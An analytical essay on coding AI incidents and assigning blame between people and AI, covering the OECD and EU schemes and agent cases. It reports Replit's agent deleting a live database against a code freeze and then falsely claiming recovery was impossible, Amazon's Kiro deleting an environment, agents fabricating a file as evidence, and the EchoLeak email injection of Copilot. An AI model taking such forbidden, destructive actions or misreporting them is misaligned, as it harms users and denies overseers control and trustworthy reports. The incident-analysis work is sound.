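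The GMF entry for the fence crash lists a driving system and a potential technical failure, namely whatever stopped the car from moving on. The scheme has no way to record the operator's role. This matters little to an engineer who collects software faults, but anyone using the same entries to work out how often AI causes accidents would attribute this crash to the software without learning that a person was driving.

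### The OECD's six links

Perset and colleagues wrote their framework for the OECD, which wants countries to collect incident reports in a common format. The framework is non-binding and complements national rules. Seven of its 29 criteria are mandatory, including how the AI system relates to the incident. For that criterion, the reporter chooses from six possible relationships or adds another.

| Link | Type of involvement | When it applies |
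|---|---|---|
| Direct cause | Direct | A malfunction or wrong output is the main reason for the incident |
| Contributing factor | Direct | The system played a secondary part |
| Failure to act | Direct | The system missed something it was expected to handle |
| Overreliance and intentional misuse | Indirect | A user trusted the system too much, or someone used it to do harm |
| Human error | Indirect | A developer, operator or user made a mistake |
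| Failure to comply with legal frameworks | Indirect | The system worked as intended but broke the law |

The links are "not mutually exclusive", and reporters are supposed to tick every one that applies. For the fence crash, they could tick "failure to act" for the stuck software and "human error" for the operator. Only this scheme lets a coder select one code for the machine's part and another for the person's.

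The codes are less helpful for identifying which person erred. "Human error" covers a data scientist who trained a model on flawed data, an operator who misread the system's advice, and a driver who grabbed the wheel at the wrong moment. These people usually work for different organisations and owe different duties. A rise in "human error" could mean more carelessness by users or by manufacturers. Reporters can specify which kind they mean only in free text, which is hard to count.

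"Overreliance and intentional misuse" is an odd combination, because it puts two problems that need different remedies under one link. The OECD's example of overreliance is a physician who accepts a wrong treatment suggested by a diagnostic tool, and its example of misuse is someone who uses facial recognition to watch people without their consent. The physician trusted the tool too much, while the person using facial recognition knew what the system would do. The physician's case also fits "direct cause", since the tool's output was wrong, so one reporter may tick one link and another may tick both.

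The example of user error is a case of shared control. An automated vehicle starts to change lanes because it has detected a collision, and the driver, who doesn't know about the collision, prevents the move. Perset and colleagues attribute this to the user. An accident investigator would first want to know whether the car had displayed the reason for the lane change. If it hadn't, many careful drivers would have resisted the unexplained swerve, and the design of the display would also be a cause. In the aircraft accidents at Strasbourg and Nagoya, the crews also didn't fully understand what the automation was doing.

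The distinction between "direct cause" and "contributing factor" resembles the NTSB's two ranks but applies only to the AI system, so a reporter can mark the software's part as secondary but not a person's. The codes also cannot distinguish failures that were both necessary for a crash from failures that were each enough to cause it. If a Level 2 system and its driver both fail to brake for a lorry, the reporter would tick "failure to act" and "overreliance" or "human error". If both steer into a barrier, the reporter would tick "direct cause" and "human error". The entries differ because the system failed to act in the first crash and acted in the second, so a reader could not tell from them that a better driver would have prevented only the first.

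The OECD framework has an optional field for the system's "maximum autonomy level", with four options. A system with no autonomy only advises a person ("human support"), one with low autonomy acts if a person approves ("human-in-the-loop"), one with medium autonomy acts unless a person steps in ("human-on-the-loop"), and one with high autonomy acts without anyone's involvement ("human-out-of-the-loop"). A robotaxi with a safety monitor would get one of the top two levels. Because the field records the maximum, the entry stays at the highest level even if a person was steering, which makes it least informative for crashes where control had just changed hands. NHTSA's earlier crash form had the same weakness, since companies entered the highest type of automation engaged in the last 30 seconds. The OECD framework has a checkbox for incidents that involve several AI systems interacting, but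 nothing comparable for a handover between a system and a person.

How the OECD chose its criteria may explain the omission. Perset and colleagues began with 88 criteria from four existing sources: an OECD classification of AI systems, the AI Incident Database, the OECD's own incident monitor and its portal for product recalls. They kept ten that appeared in at least three of the four, and added 19 that supplied other essential details. None of the four sources was designed for accidents in which control passes back and forth between people and automated systems. Perset and colleagues accept that some regions or contexts may need further guidelines, for example to collect information about causes from people with privileged access.

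### "Directly or indirectly"

The EU AI Act sets a causal test for which incidents must be reported. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. An incident or malfunction qualifies if it "directly or indirectly leads to" a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, "or the reasonable likelihood of such a link". The deadline is generally 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, or two days if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure.

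The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains causation with the but-for test. An incident is causal if the harm "in its concrete form" would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. The phrase "in its concrete form" could matter when either of two errors was enough to cause harm. If a system and its user both steer towards a barrier, correcting the system would not have prevented a collision, but it might have changed the angle or moment of impact. If the concrete form of the harm includes such details, the system's error meets the test. The draft does not specify how much detail counts.

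The guidance also gives examples of indirect causes. In one, an AI system misreads a medical image and the physician then makes a wrong diagnosis. In another, recruitment software discards good candidates because of their gender or ethnicity and the employer considers only those who are left. A provider must therefore report even when a person's decision comes between the software's error and the harm. In every example, the AI errs first and a person or organisation then relies on it. The guidance gives no example of software failing to catch a person's mistake, although many supervised systems exist partly to catch such mistakes.

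A later paragraph of the draft narrows the test so that causation counts only when someone uses the system for its intended purpose or misuses it in a reasonably foreseeable way, and when the incident is not due to "unexpected errors by the system-users". Suppose a technician enters the wrong load limit for a lift, the AI system that should reject such entries accepts it, and somebody is hurt. The provider could call the technician's mistake unexpected and not report the incident, even though its own software was also a but-for cause. The draft does not specify whether "due to" means wholly or partly due to, so it is unclear whether providers must report incidents with shared causes.

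Overreliance should not fall under this exclusion, because a provider would struggle to call it unexpected after so many crashes and experiments in which people stopped watching a machine that usually worked. But the provider decides first, and it has an interest in the answer. It may also know little about what the person did, since the software often runs at another company, which the Act calls the deployer. Under the draft, deployers should tell the provider about a serious incident within 24 hours.

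The fence crash would not be reportable under Article 73 even if it had happened in Europe. According to the draft, the Act's reporting rules do not cover AI systems in motor vehicles and aircraft because those products have their own rules. The damage to the fence might also be too minor. Under the draft's rough guide, property damage is serious if the property can no longer serve its purpose, and the damage should exceed 5% of the purchase price.

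A separate article covers the most capable general-purpose models, and the Commission has published their own template. According to the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, filing such a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and the same is true of crash reports in the United States. The EU rules may also miss some incidents. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) considers that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, was reportable, but warns that future incidents may not be.

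It is hard to say whether Article 73 applies yet. It was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU adopted an amending regulation, often called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The text on EUR-Lex postpones the rules on which systems count as high-risk and most of the duties attached to them. These now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. The postponement does not mention Article 73.

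Two sources disagree about when the incident-reporting duty applies. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the two later dates for incident reporting as well. *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus*, from the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, lists the duty as applicable since 2 August 2026 to AI in some regulated products. The bank's reading seems more workable, because a duty on providers of high-risk systems has little effect until the rules defining those systems apply, but the tracker's reading is closer to the letter of the amendment.

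The guidance is also unfinished. Article 73 required the European Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft that September and invited comments until 7 November (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Latvijas Banka, writing after the July 2026 amendment, still describes it as a draft.

### The fence crash in five schemes

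The entries below are the ones a careful coder would probably make if they knew everything that Tesla eventually published.

| Scheme | Entry for the fence crash | Can it show that both were causes? | Can it show the order? | Can it show who had control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT causal taxonomy | Human; unintentional; post-deployment | No | No | No |
| CSETv1 | Tangible harm; possible link to the technology; a person supervising | Only by implication | No | Only the normal arrangement |
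| GMF | Driving system; a potential technical failure | No | No | No |
| OECD framework | Failure to act; human error; medium or high autonomy | Yes | No | Only the system's maximum autonomy |
| EU Article 73 | None, because cars are outside its scope | Yes, where a person relied on the AI | Only as far as "indirectly" implies that the AI came first | No |

A reader would blame a person after seeing only the MIT entry, but the software after seeing only the GMF entry. The codes alone would not show that both entries describe the same crash.

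All the databases also allow a written description, and a few sentences are enough to tell a reader that a remote operator took over from a stuck car and hit a fence. That explanation is lost when people count entries, because they count only the codes.

### Counts and agreement

The MIT repository's first edition, in 2024, attributed about half of its risks to AI and about a third to humans. These shares reflect the wording of entries in earlier lists. They don't measure how often AI or people cause real accidents, so they don't apply to incidents.

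If each incident could have only one entity, shares based on real incidents would depend on how coders entered the ones caused by both a person and an AI. Suppose that in 100 incidents, the AI alone caused 40, a person alone caused 20, and both together caused the other 40. If coders enter every shared incident under the person, humans account for 60% of the total. If they enter them all under the AI, humans account for 20%. If they use "other", the split is 40% AI, 20% human and 40% other, and readers would probably take the last group for odd cases.

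The AI Incident Database's taxonomies cover only some of its incidents, so a percentage calculated from the coded incidents may not hold for the rest unless the annotators happened to choose a representative selection. The whole database also depends on what journalists and volunteers noticed.

There is less to go on about whether coders agree with each other. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the categories overlap, so even reasonable people may classify an incident differently, but this is an argument and not a measurement. A measurement would also have to allow for luck. Imagine that two coders each label 80 of 100 incidents "AI" and 20 "human", and that their labels match in 74. That sounds respectable. But two people who handed out labels in those proportions at random would match in about 68. The usual correction, Cohen's kappa, divides the agreement above chance by the most that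 was possible:

(0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.19

On this scale, 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In the example, each coder classified 20 incidents as human-caused, but they agreed on only seven. Those are also the incidents that matter most to people who study blame.

Even when reporters can tick several boxes, two who agree on every fact of the physician's case might tick different ones. The OECD's six links and "other" allow 127 combinations. Automatic coding would be more consistent, and the OECD's monitor already publishes AI-generated explanations of why an event counts as an incident. But a program that always resolved shared cases in favour of the same party would be perfectly consistent and still wrong about many of them.

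### What simple codes are good for

Most people who report an AI incident are not investigators. Perset and colleagues want anyone to be able to submit a report, so they made few criteria mandatory and offer ready-made answers that are easy to compare. A form that required reporters to reconstruct who was in control from second to second would get few answers, and many of those would be guesses. Perset and colleagues also argue that countries should settle on a format early, because aligning separate systems later would be costly.

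Reports from ordinary people are worth having because some harms are so spread out that the company running the system may never see them, and only the people affected can report them. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. A short list of plain options is a reasonable place to start for someone who has just lost a loan or been hit by a delivery robot.

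Simple codes also work well for some purposes. A regulator who wants to know whether complaints about hiring software are rising needs the sector, the date and the type of harm, but not a theory of causation. Sidhu and colleagues argue that conflicting legal definitions cause friction because they determine people's obligations, but that several taxonomies can coexist, since one may sort incidents by cause and another by harm.

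Incident forms can allow more than one cause and still be simple. Ticking two boxes takes a reporter no longer than deciding which one to tick, and the OECD's format is as simple as MIT's but loses less information. Simplicity is a better reason to leave out a field for the order of events, since a bystander often doesn't know it. Aviation authorities use much more detailed coding schemes, but trained investigators fill them in.

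### First reports and final reports

A sparse first report does little harm if a better one follows. In the first hours, the people involved are trying to stop the damage and may not have read the logs, so a confident statement about cause would often be wrong. A regulator mainly needs to know that something has happened and whether it could happen elsewhere. A few fields may be enough for that early warning, but not to explain the incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists seven features that designers of a reporting system must settle, including the policy goal and what happens after someone files a report.

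Under the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity rules, as the European Commission's draft describes them, an organisation sends an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within a month of that notification.

The EU AI Act is looser. A provider may send an incomplete first report, "followed by a complete report", but Article 73 sets no deadline for the complete one. The provider must investigate without delay, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft guidance gives modifying log files and overwriting training data as examples. These are sensible protections for evidence of who had control. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of the first notification, so it may have to act before anyone knows whether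 the software or its user caused the incident.

Public databases usually have no second stage of investigation. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), whose framework is for software agents, finds that existing AI incident initiatives do not systematically record what investigators need to identify causes. One reason is that reporting is voluntary, and developers rarely share sensitive material such as internal logs. Database editors can follow up only on published information, so if the company keeps its inquiry private and journalists lose interest, the first account is never revised.

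The fence crash was nearly such a case. Tesla released its narrative about ten months after the crash. Until then, the public columns showed an engaged automated system and no remote operator, so a coder would have had good reason to enter "AI". An editor who had filed the crash in 2025 would have had to notice the new version, reopen the entry and change the code.

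## Actions that a person delegated or approved

In the fence crash, a person was steering when the car mounted the kerb. Someone who gives a task to a software agent may not be watching when the harm happens. In 2024 the AI researcher Buck Shlegeris asked an agent to connect to another computer on the same network, then walked away and forgot about it. According to Ezell and colleagues, the agent went on to make changes that left the computer unusable. Shlegeris had set the goal and let the agent run commands, but he had not chosen the commands that did the damage.

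### Instructions, permissions and approvals

In an AI agent, a language model plans a step, other software carries it out, and the model uses the result to plan the next step. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, notes that the software around the model may also pause at checkpoints until a person approves.

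A person can control an agent in three ways. Instructions describe what the model should do, but it may not follow them. Permissions are settings in other systems, such as a database that accepts or rejects commands from the agent's account. Approvals block a particular step until someone agrees to it. After an accident, an investigator first needs to know how the harmful action related to the agent's instructions and permissions.

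| What the agent did | Example | What to find out first |
|---|---|---|
| Used a permission that someone granted in error | An agent meant to repair test servers can also delete live ones, and does | Who set the permission, and why the agent used it |
| Did something its instructions forbade but its permissions allowed | The user says not to touch the database, and the agent deletes it | Whether the instruction was in the model's input, and why nothing enforced it |
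| Got round its permissions | An agent that cannot issue refunds gets another agent to issue one | How the other agent checked the request |
| Stayed within both | An agent with orders to cut storage costs deletes old backups | Who chose the goal, and whether that person could have foreseen the method |

Reid and colleagues call the refund case a "confused deputy" failure. Language models are prone to it because developers generally don't train them to question whether an instruction comes from someone entitled to give it.

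Granting too broad a permission can be a breach of duty, but it only makes the harm possible and does not explain why the agent used the permission. Companies that run agents have a reason to cite only the permission when explaining the harm, while companies that are customers of an agent's maker have a reason to cite only the agent's choice.

### When an approval is control

A log entry may look the same whether an approval was an informed decision or a routine click. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, uses four conditions, proposed by Sterz and colleagues in 2024, to decide whether a human reviewer has real control. The reviewer must be able to stop or change the action, and must be able to see the relevant information before the action takes effect. The reviewer must also be free to decide, without a forced default or an unmanageable queue, and must intend and be prepared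 to do the job. Jarmak points out that nobody has validated these conditions empirically, but they are still useful to an investigator because evidence can show whether each one held in a particular case.

Suppose an agent asks an engineer to approve 120 harmless commands in a day, and the engineer approves each within two seconds. The next command would delete a customer's database, and the engineer approves that too. The log records this approval the same way it would if the engineer had studied the command for ten minutes.

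Reid and colleagues warn that reviewers who face repeated requests get worn down and begin approving them by reflex. They suggest tracking how long reviewers spend on each request, how often they overrule the agent, and how many planted errors they catch. The last is probably the best measure. Time alone can mislead, since an engineer who read the whole plan that morning may need only two seconds, and one who took ten minutes may not have been reading the request.

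Approval rates can mislead too. In an example from Jarmak, a reviewer approves every database query, but only after correcting the customer, the dates or the system it targets. The approval rate is 100%, but the agent would have made a serious mistake every time if it had worked alone.

Some approvals have no effect on what happens. Jarmak designed an approval queue, audited it, and found that scripts could bypass it when components were missing. The software also did not validate how it built commands, so a careful reviewer could have approved one action and had the system run another. Jarmak concludes that responsibility should go only to people who have the authority, information, tools and time to change the outcome.

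### Replit's shared database

Replit is an online service where people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was using it to build an app. After nine days the agent deleted the live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and about as many company profiles, according to SaaStr. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, during which nothing was supposed to change, and had given eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent also had instructions to show all proposed changes before making them, SFist (2025) reported.

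The agent then said, wrongly, that nobody could restore the data. Lemkin recovered it manually, according to Fortune (2025), but an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) records "permanent data loss".

The two sides largely agreed about the cause. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, did not blame Lemkin. NDTV reported that he called the deletion unacceptable and promised a refund and a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened". SaaStr thought the biggest problem was that the agent could work directly on the live database. It also asked "Our fault?", because the team had not realized that the test and live versions of the app shared one database.

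On both accounts, the agent did something its instructions forbade but its permissions allowed. If the databases had been separate, the same command would have destroyed only test data, so the shared database and the agent's command were both but-for causes. Replit soon announced that it would separate them, and according to its current documentation, agents work on the development database.

Lemkin had to repeat his order eleven times, which makes it hard to argue that the instruction was unclear but also gave him good reason to doubt that the agent would follow it. SaaStr answers that Replit gave its users no way to enforce a freeze. This is a strong answer, although Lemkin could have stopped using the agent while live data was at risk.

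The agent's reason for running the command is less clear. Tom's Hardware quotes the agent as writing that it had "panicked instead of thinking", but the model generated this text afterwards, when Lemkin asked for an explanation, so it is not a record of how the model chose the command. The model's full input just before the deletion would be better evidence, and would show whether the warnings were still there after more than a hundred hours of work. The log should also show whether the software ever asked Lemkin for approval.

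The false reply about recovery has at least two possible explanations. The model may have made it up despite having the relevant facts, or it may have had no information about backups. SaaStr reports that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on the subject. If so, the model still should not have answered confidently, but Replit could have prevented the mistake by supplying the documents.

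### Kiro and "user error"

Amazon's engineers use Kiro, the company's coding agent, to run its cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Citing the Financial Times, The Standard reported that in December 2025 engineers let Kiro make certain changes and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted a customer system for 13 hours.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customers contacted Amazon about it. Amazon argued that a misconfigured role could cause the same problem with any developer tool, or without one. It also denied the newspaper's claim that a second incident had affected AWS.

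Amazon's explanation could be accurate but incomplete. A narrower role would have blocked the deletion, so the permission was a but-for cause. If the Financial Times is right about what Kiro did, a less drastic repair would have avoided the interruption, so the agent's choice was also a but-for cause. With an ordinary tool, an engineer with too much access still has to choose the destructive command. Amazon did not say in its statement what Kiro did or who chose that action.

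"User error" also leaves unclear which person made the error, since the engineer who ran Kiro may not have set up the role. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon said Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but this engineer had broader permissions than expected. There are still at least three possibilities. If Kiro displayed the deletion and the engineer approved it, "user error" is a fair description, provided the display made the consequences clear. If the engineer approved only a general request to fix the problem, they delegated the choice of method, and the question is whether anyone could have foreseen a deletion. If the broad role meant that Kiro never asked, nobody approved the deletion, and whoever configured the role bears more of the responsibility.

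The engineer's request, Kiro's log of prompts and commands, and the history of the role's settings would probably settle the matter. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, AWS wrote an internal report on the cause but did not publish it. The newspaper relied on four unnamed people, who may have had their own reasons for talking. Amazon can see the evidence but has an interest in the answer because it sells Kiro.

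The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* notes that the tools reportedly had an operator's permissions and that AWS made peer review mandatory only after the incident. If those permissions had been the only weakness, correcting them would have been enough. Amazon also required a second person to review access to live systems, which suggests that it saw a problem with approval too, though a cautious company might add the safeguard anyway.

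### People who acted on a machine's advice

Amazon explained the cause of a later incident more fully. In that case, an AI tool gave advice instead of acting autonomously. In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four serious failures in a week, one of which kept customers from checking out for about six hours. Fortune (2026), again citing the Financial Times, reported that internal documents had linked the failures to Amazon's AI initiatives. Amazon replied that the incidents were unrelated and that none involved AI-written code. It said that in one, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and that Amazon's systems had let the mistake spread further than it should have.

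Amazon called the cause of that incident "unrelated to AI", which is hard to reconcile with its own description. The outdated page, the tool's inference, the engineer's decision and the weak limits on damage may all have been but-for causes. The tool was a but-for cause unless the engineer would have made the same mistake without it, for example by reading the same page. Whether the engineer was at fault depends partly on whether the tool showed its source and the source's date, and on what Amazon had told its staff about checking such advice.

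Outdated information also features in accounts of the American strike that hit a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that the retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision, and that Bloomberg found Maven, Palantir's targeting system, had recommended the site. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American press reports, adds that an analyst had noticed by 2019 that the former military site had changed, but had recorded this in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. Some staff at US Central Command had expected Maven to flag outdated data. Palantir said that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in intelligence. These accounts are compatible,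 because a person can make the final decision based on a recommendation that nobody has checked. To judge the approval, an investigator would need to know what Maven displayed, how long the approver had, and whose job it was to check the age of the images. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reports that Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. According to EconoTimes, the AI's role was still unresolved when Petraeus spoke on 23 October 2026 because the Pentagon had not published its own inquiry.

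### The records an investigator needs

Ezell and colleagues adapt the methods that aviation investigators use for human error. They sort the possible causes of an agent incident into three groups and list the records that would help confirm or exclude each. The last column applies their scheme to Replit.

| Factors | What they cover | Most useful records | Possible factors in the Replit case |
|---|---|---|---|
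| System | Training, the developer's standing instructions, and the software around the model | Documentation, change logs, logs of the surrounding software | No check that blocked destructive commands |
| Contextual | The task, the tools and the information available | User's instructions, outside data, details of each tool and its access | Access to live data; no documentation on backups |
| Cognitive | Errors in observing, understanding, deciding or acting | The model's reasoning, replies and actions | Misreading empty search results; overriding the freeze |

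Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" as a label for observable errors and do not mean that an agent thinks as people do. The model's reasoning text, its actions and their timestamps are relevant to all three groups. Reasoning that the model produced before it acted is better evidence than a later explanation, but it can still misrepresent what led to the action.

Ezell and colleagues want incident reports to identify the exact version of the model and the tools involved, with private details removed from any logs. They want developers to keep the complete logs for investigators who ask, including the state of each tool before and after the incident and how the agent got access to it. Investigators need this information to recognise a permission granted in error. But the logs may not be kept for long. Anthropic, for example, stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default when Ezell and colleagues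 wrote, and some customers have agreements under which the AI company stores nothing.

Without such records, the scheme yields only hypotheses. Ezell and colleagues apply it to EchoLeak, a weakness that researchers found in Microsoft's Copilot assistant. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. They could not tell from public information whether the model had failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's or had distinguished them and complied anyway.

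The scheme describes the agent much better than the person, which is a weakness for shared control. It counts a vague request or excessive access as a contextual factor, but it has no category for a reviewer who approves an action without reading it, and the logs it recommends do not explicitly include approvals. Jarmak's proposed record would fill much of that gap. For each proposed action, it stores how much freedom the agent had, what the reviewer decided or changed, the outcome, and any later reversal. It would still need to include what was on the reviewer's screen.

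### Triage and verdict

Jarmak distinguishes triage, which ranks the cases or steps most worth investigating, from a verdict, which names the responsible action and gives evidence that another reviewer can challenge. An automated guess may be good enough for triage, but Jarmak wants a named person to make any decision that would change a repair or assign responsibility. If the evidence fits several causes, the correct verdict is "unresolved", with a note of the missing observation that would have distinguished between them. The Kiro case is unresolved on the public evidence, which doesn't show what the engineer saw and approved.

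Experiments from 2025 support this caution. Jarmak cites Zhang and colleagues, who collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent AI systems and had experts mark the responsible agent and the decisive step in each failure. The best automated method identified the agent in 53.5% of cases and the step in 14.2%. Ma and colleagues later raised the figure for steps to 36.2%. Current models may well do better, but part of the difficulty lies in the expert answers. *DoVer* (2025) reports that annotators reviewed the logs separately and then settled their differences by discussion, and it gives an example in which the correct answer is ambiguous.

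Researchers also define the decisive step differently. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a but-for test, under which a step is decisive if correcting it would have rescued the task. If several steps pass this test, the earliest one counts by convention. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) instead defines it as the earliest step after which failure was inevitable.

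Suppose one agent copies the wrong bank account number from an invoice, a second agent checks and approves the payment, and a third sends the money, which nobody can get back. Under the but-for definition, copying the number is the decisive step because it is the earliest error whose correction would have prevented the loss. Under the other definition, the decisive step is sending the money, if the third agent could still have refused. Neither definition makes the second agent's approval the decisive step, although that agent's job was to check the number.

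Jarmak's approach can hold the checker responsible, because responsibility depends on which component had the task of catching the error under the rules in force at the time. If nobody had told the second agent to check account numbers, it should not be responsible just because it could have noticed the error. Like Halpern's use of norms to choose among omissions, this approach has the drawback that the answer depends on how clearly someone assigned the tasks beforehand.

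### Several agents, and whose they were

Reid and colleagues identify three reasons why people may fail to work out which agent caused an outcome. The record may be incomplete. The record may be complete, but the decisive step may be hard to identify. Or the harm may have come from many actions that were each reasonable, with no decisive step among them.

They think better record-keeping can solve the first two problems. That seems right for incomplete records but too optimistic for unclear steps. In the payment example, everyone could have a perfect log and still disagree because they use different definitions.

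Jarmak gives an example with no decisive error. Two agents start from the same version of a program, and each makes a valid change, but the changes conflict when someone combines them. Each change passes the but-for test, since there would be no conflict without it, yet neither agent did anything wrong. A log sorted by completion time would make the slower agent look responsible. The fault, if there is one, may lie with whoever designed the process without a check for conflicts. Reid and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which people will answer for the system, so that accountability does not depend on finding a single step at fault.

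A public experiment called the AI Village shows how an error can become a group's responsibility. In mid-2025, several agents were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 referred to a nonexistent list of 93 contacts. Another agent, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, was asked to look up the list and created an empty file with a matching name. Other agents then took the file as proof that the list was real. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. The first error was o3's, but the file made it much harder to correct. A record of who had created the file, and from what, would have exposed the problem.

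Even when a log identifies the right agent and records every command it ran, it may not show who delegated the task. Reid and colleagues describe organisations in which agents act through shared accounts, or serve several people without recording who asked for what. They recommend giving every agent its own identity, with a named owner, and consider the necessary technology mature.

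## Does blame fall too heavily on human operators?

After an accident, the operator is usually easier to identify than whoever designed the machine or delegated the task. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that operators therefore take the blame for failures they could do little to control. Elish compares the operator, who protects the technology by absorbing blame, to a car's crumple zone, which protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

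### The moral crumple zone

Elish's argument starts from the premise that designers, managers and regulators all share control of a complex system, often through decisions made years before an accident, and that software does much of the work when it happens. But the operator is the person police and journalists can see. After the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, television stations repeatedly showed footage of the test operator glancing down and then gasping.

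Formal rules also direct attention to the operator. American aviation rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft. Regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If an autopilot meets that standard, the pilot seems to be the only part of the system that can have failed. Elish concludes that operators receive blame out of proportion to their control.

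It is hard to dispute that control is shared or that operators are conspicuous. The argument also assumes that people who assign blame don't allow for how little control the operator had, which is more doubtful. Elish supports this assumption mainly with press coverage of three accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off cooling pumps because misleading instruments led them to believe there was plenty of water, and early headlines cited human error. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the airspeed sensors froze and a pilot stalled the aircraft, killing all 228 people on board. American news outlets concentrated on the pilots, although Airbus already knew that these sensors could freeze and had begun replacing them on other aircraft. In Tempe, the police chief said within days that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the operator were possible.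 The NTSB described the software's failures two months later.

Elish also describes a case in which blame fell on the machine and its manufacturer rather than the operators. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, because of a software error that appeared when technicians typed commands quickly. A New York Times headline attributed a fatal dose to a "Computer Mistake". Elish points out that the technicians could not see the malfunction. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, and by then inquiries had assigned fault to the manufacturer. On this account, operators are most at risk of unfair blame when an accident is sudden and public, and when they seem to have had a chance to prevent it.

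One objection is that some operators are plainly negligent. The Philadelphia driver was drunk and speeding, and the Uber operator was paid largely to watch the road. Elish accepts that the Three Mile Island operators made the accident worse. But one person's negligence doesn't reduce anyone else's, and blaming a negligent operator can still draw attention away from a negligent company. The test for excessive blame is whether a careful person with the same information and the same few seconds would have prevented the harm.

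The evidence is also thin. Elish chose a few famous accidents and quoted headlines about them, which doesn't establish how often operators get too much blame. Blaming operators doesn't always protect the technology either, since Elish herself notes that Three Mile Island profoundly shaped the American nuclear industry. She also writes about public perceptions, mostly in the United States, not about legal liability. Experiments can test those perceptions, and court cases can show whether judges and juries share them.

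### Experiments that seem to disagree

In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), a preprint of work that Awad and colleagues published in 2020, participants read about cars with two drivers. One had the main control and the other could step in, and either could be a person or a machine. In some stories the main driver was about to hit a pedestrian and the second failed to intervene, so both made mistakes. When one driver was a person and the other a machine, participants consistently blamed the machine less. They blamed the two drivers similarly when both were people or both were machines.

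In other stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver intervened unnecessarily, killing a pedestrian. Participants blamed the driver who had intervened, and did so about equally whether it was a person or a machine. They blamed human drivers more than machines when both had made mistakes, as happened in most of the supervised-driving crashes that the NTSB investigated.

Liu and Du found what looks like the opposite. According to the Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* (2021), participants who considered hypothetical crashes of partly automated cars blamed the automated system and its manufacturer for a crash the system caused more than they blamed the driver for a crash the driver caused. They also thought the victim of a system-caused crash should get more compensation, and they judged such a crash more severe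 and less acceptable, whether it injured or killed someone. Liu and Du attribute this to the stronger negative feelings that these crashes provoke.

Much of the conflict between the two studies comes from their different comparisons. Awad's team asked people to judge two parties who had both failed in the same crash, while Liu and Du compared judgments of separate crashes. Someone could be more horrified by a machine that runs over a pedestrian than by a person who does, and still think that a driver who should have stopped the machine deserves most of the blame. Some disagreement remains, because Awad's team found about equal blame for people and machines when only one of them had erred, and Liu and Du did not in similar cases.

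In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), Carro and Lagnado varied how much an AI system decided in a scenario where it stole money by hacking bank accounts. Three groups of 52 to 56 people each read a different version. Participants rated the AI and its user separately, from 0 to 100, on how much each had caused the loss and how much each was to blame.

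| Who decided what | Cause: AI | Cause: user | Blame: AI | Blame: user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking | 62.2 | 82.0 | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and the AI chose hacking | 79.5 | 50.9 | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 78.1 | 48.0 | 73.2 | 49.4 |

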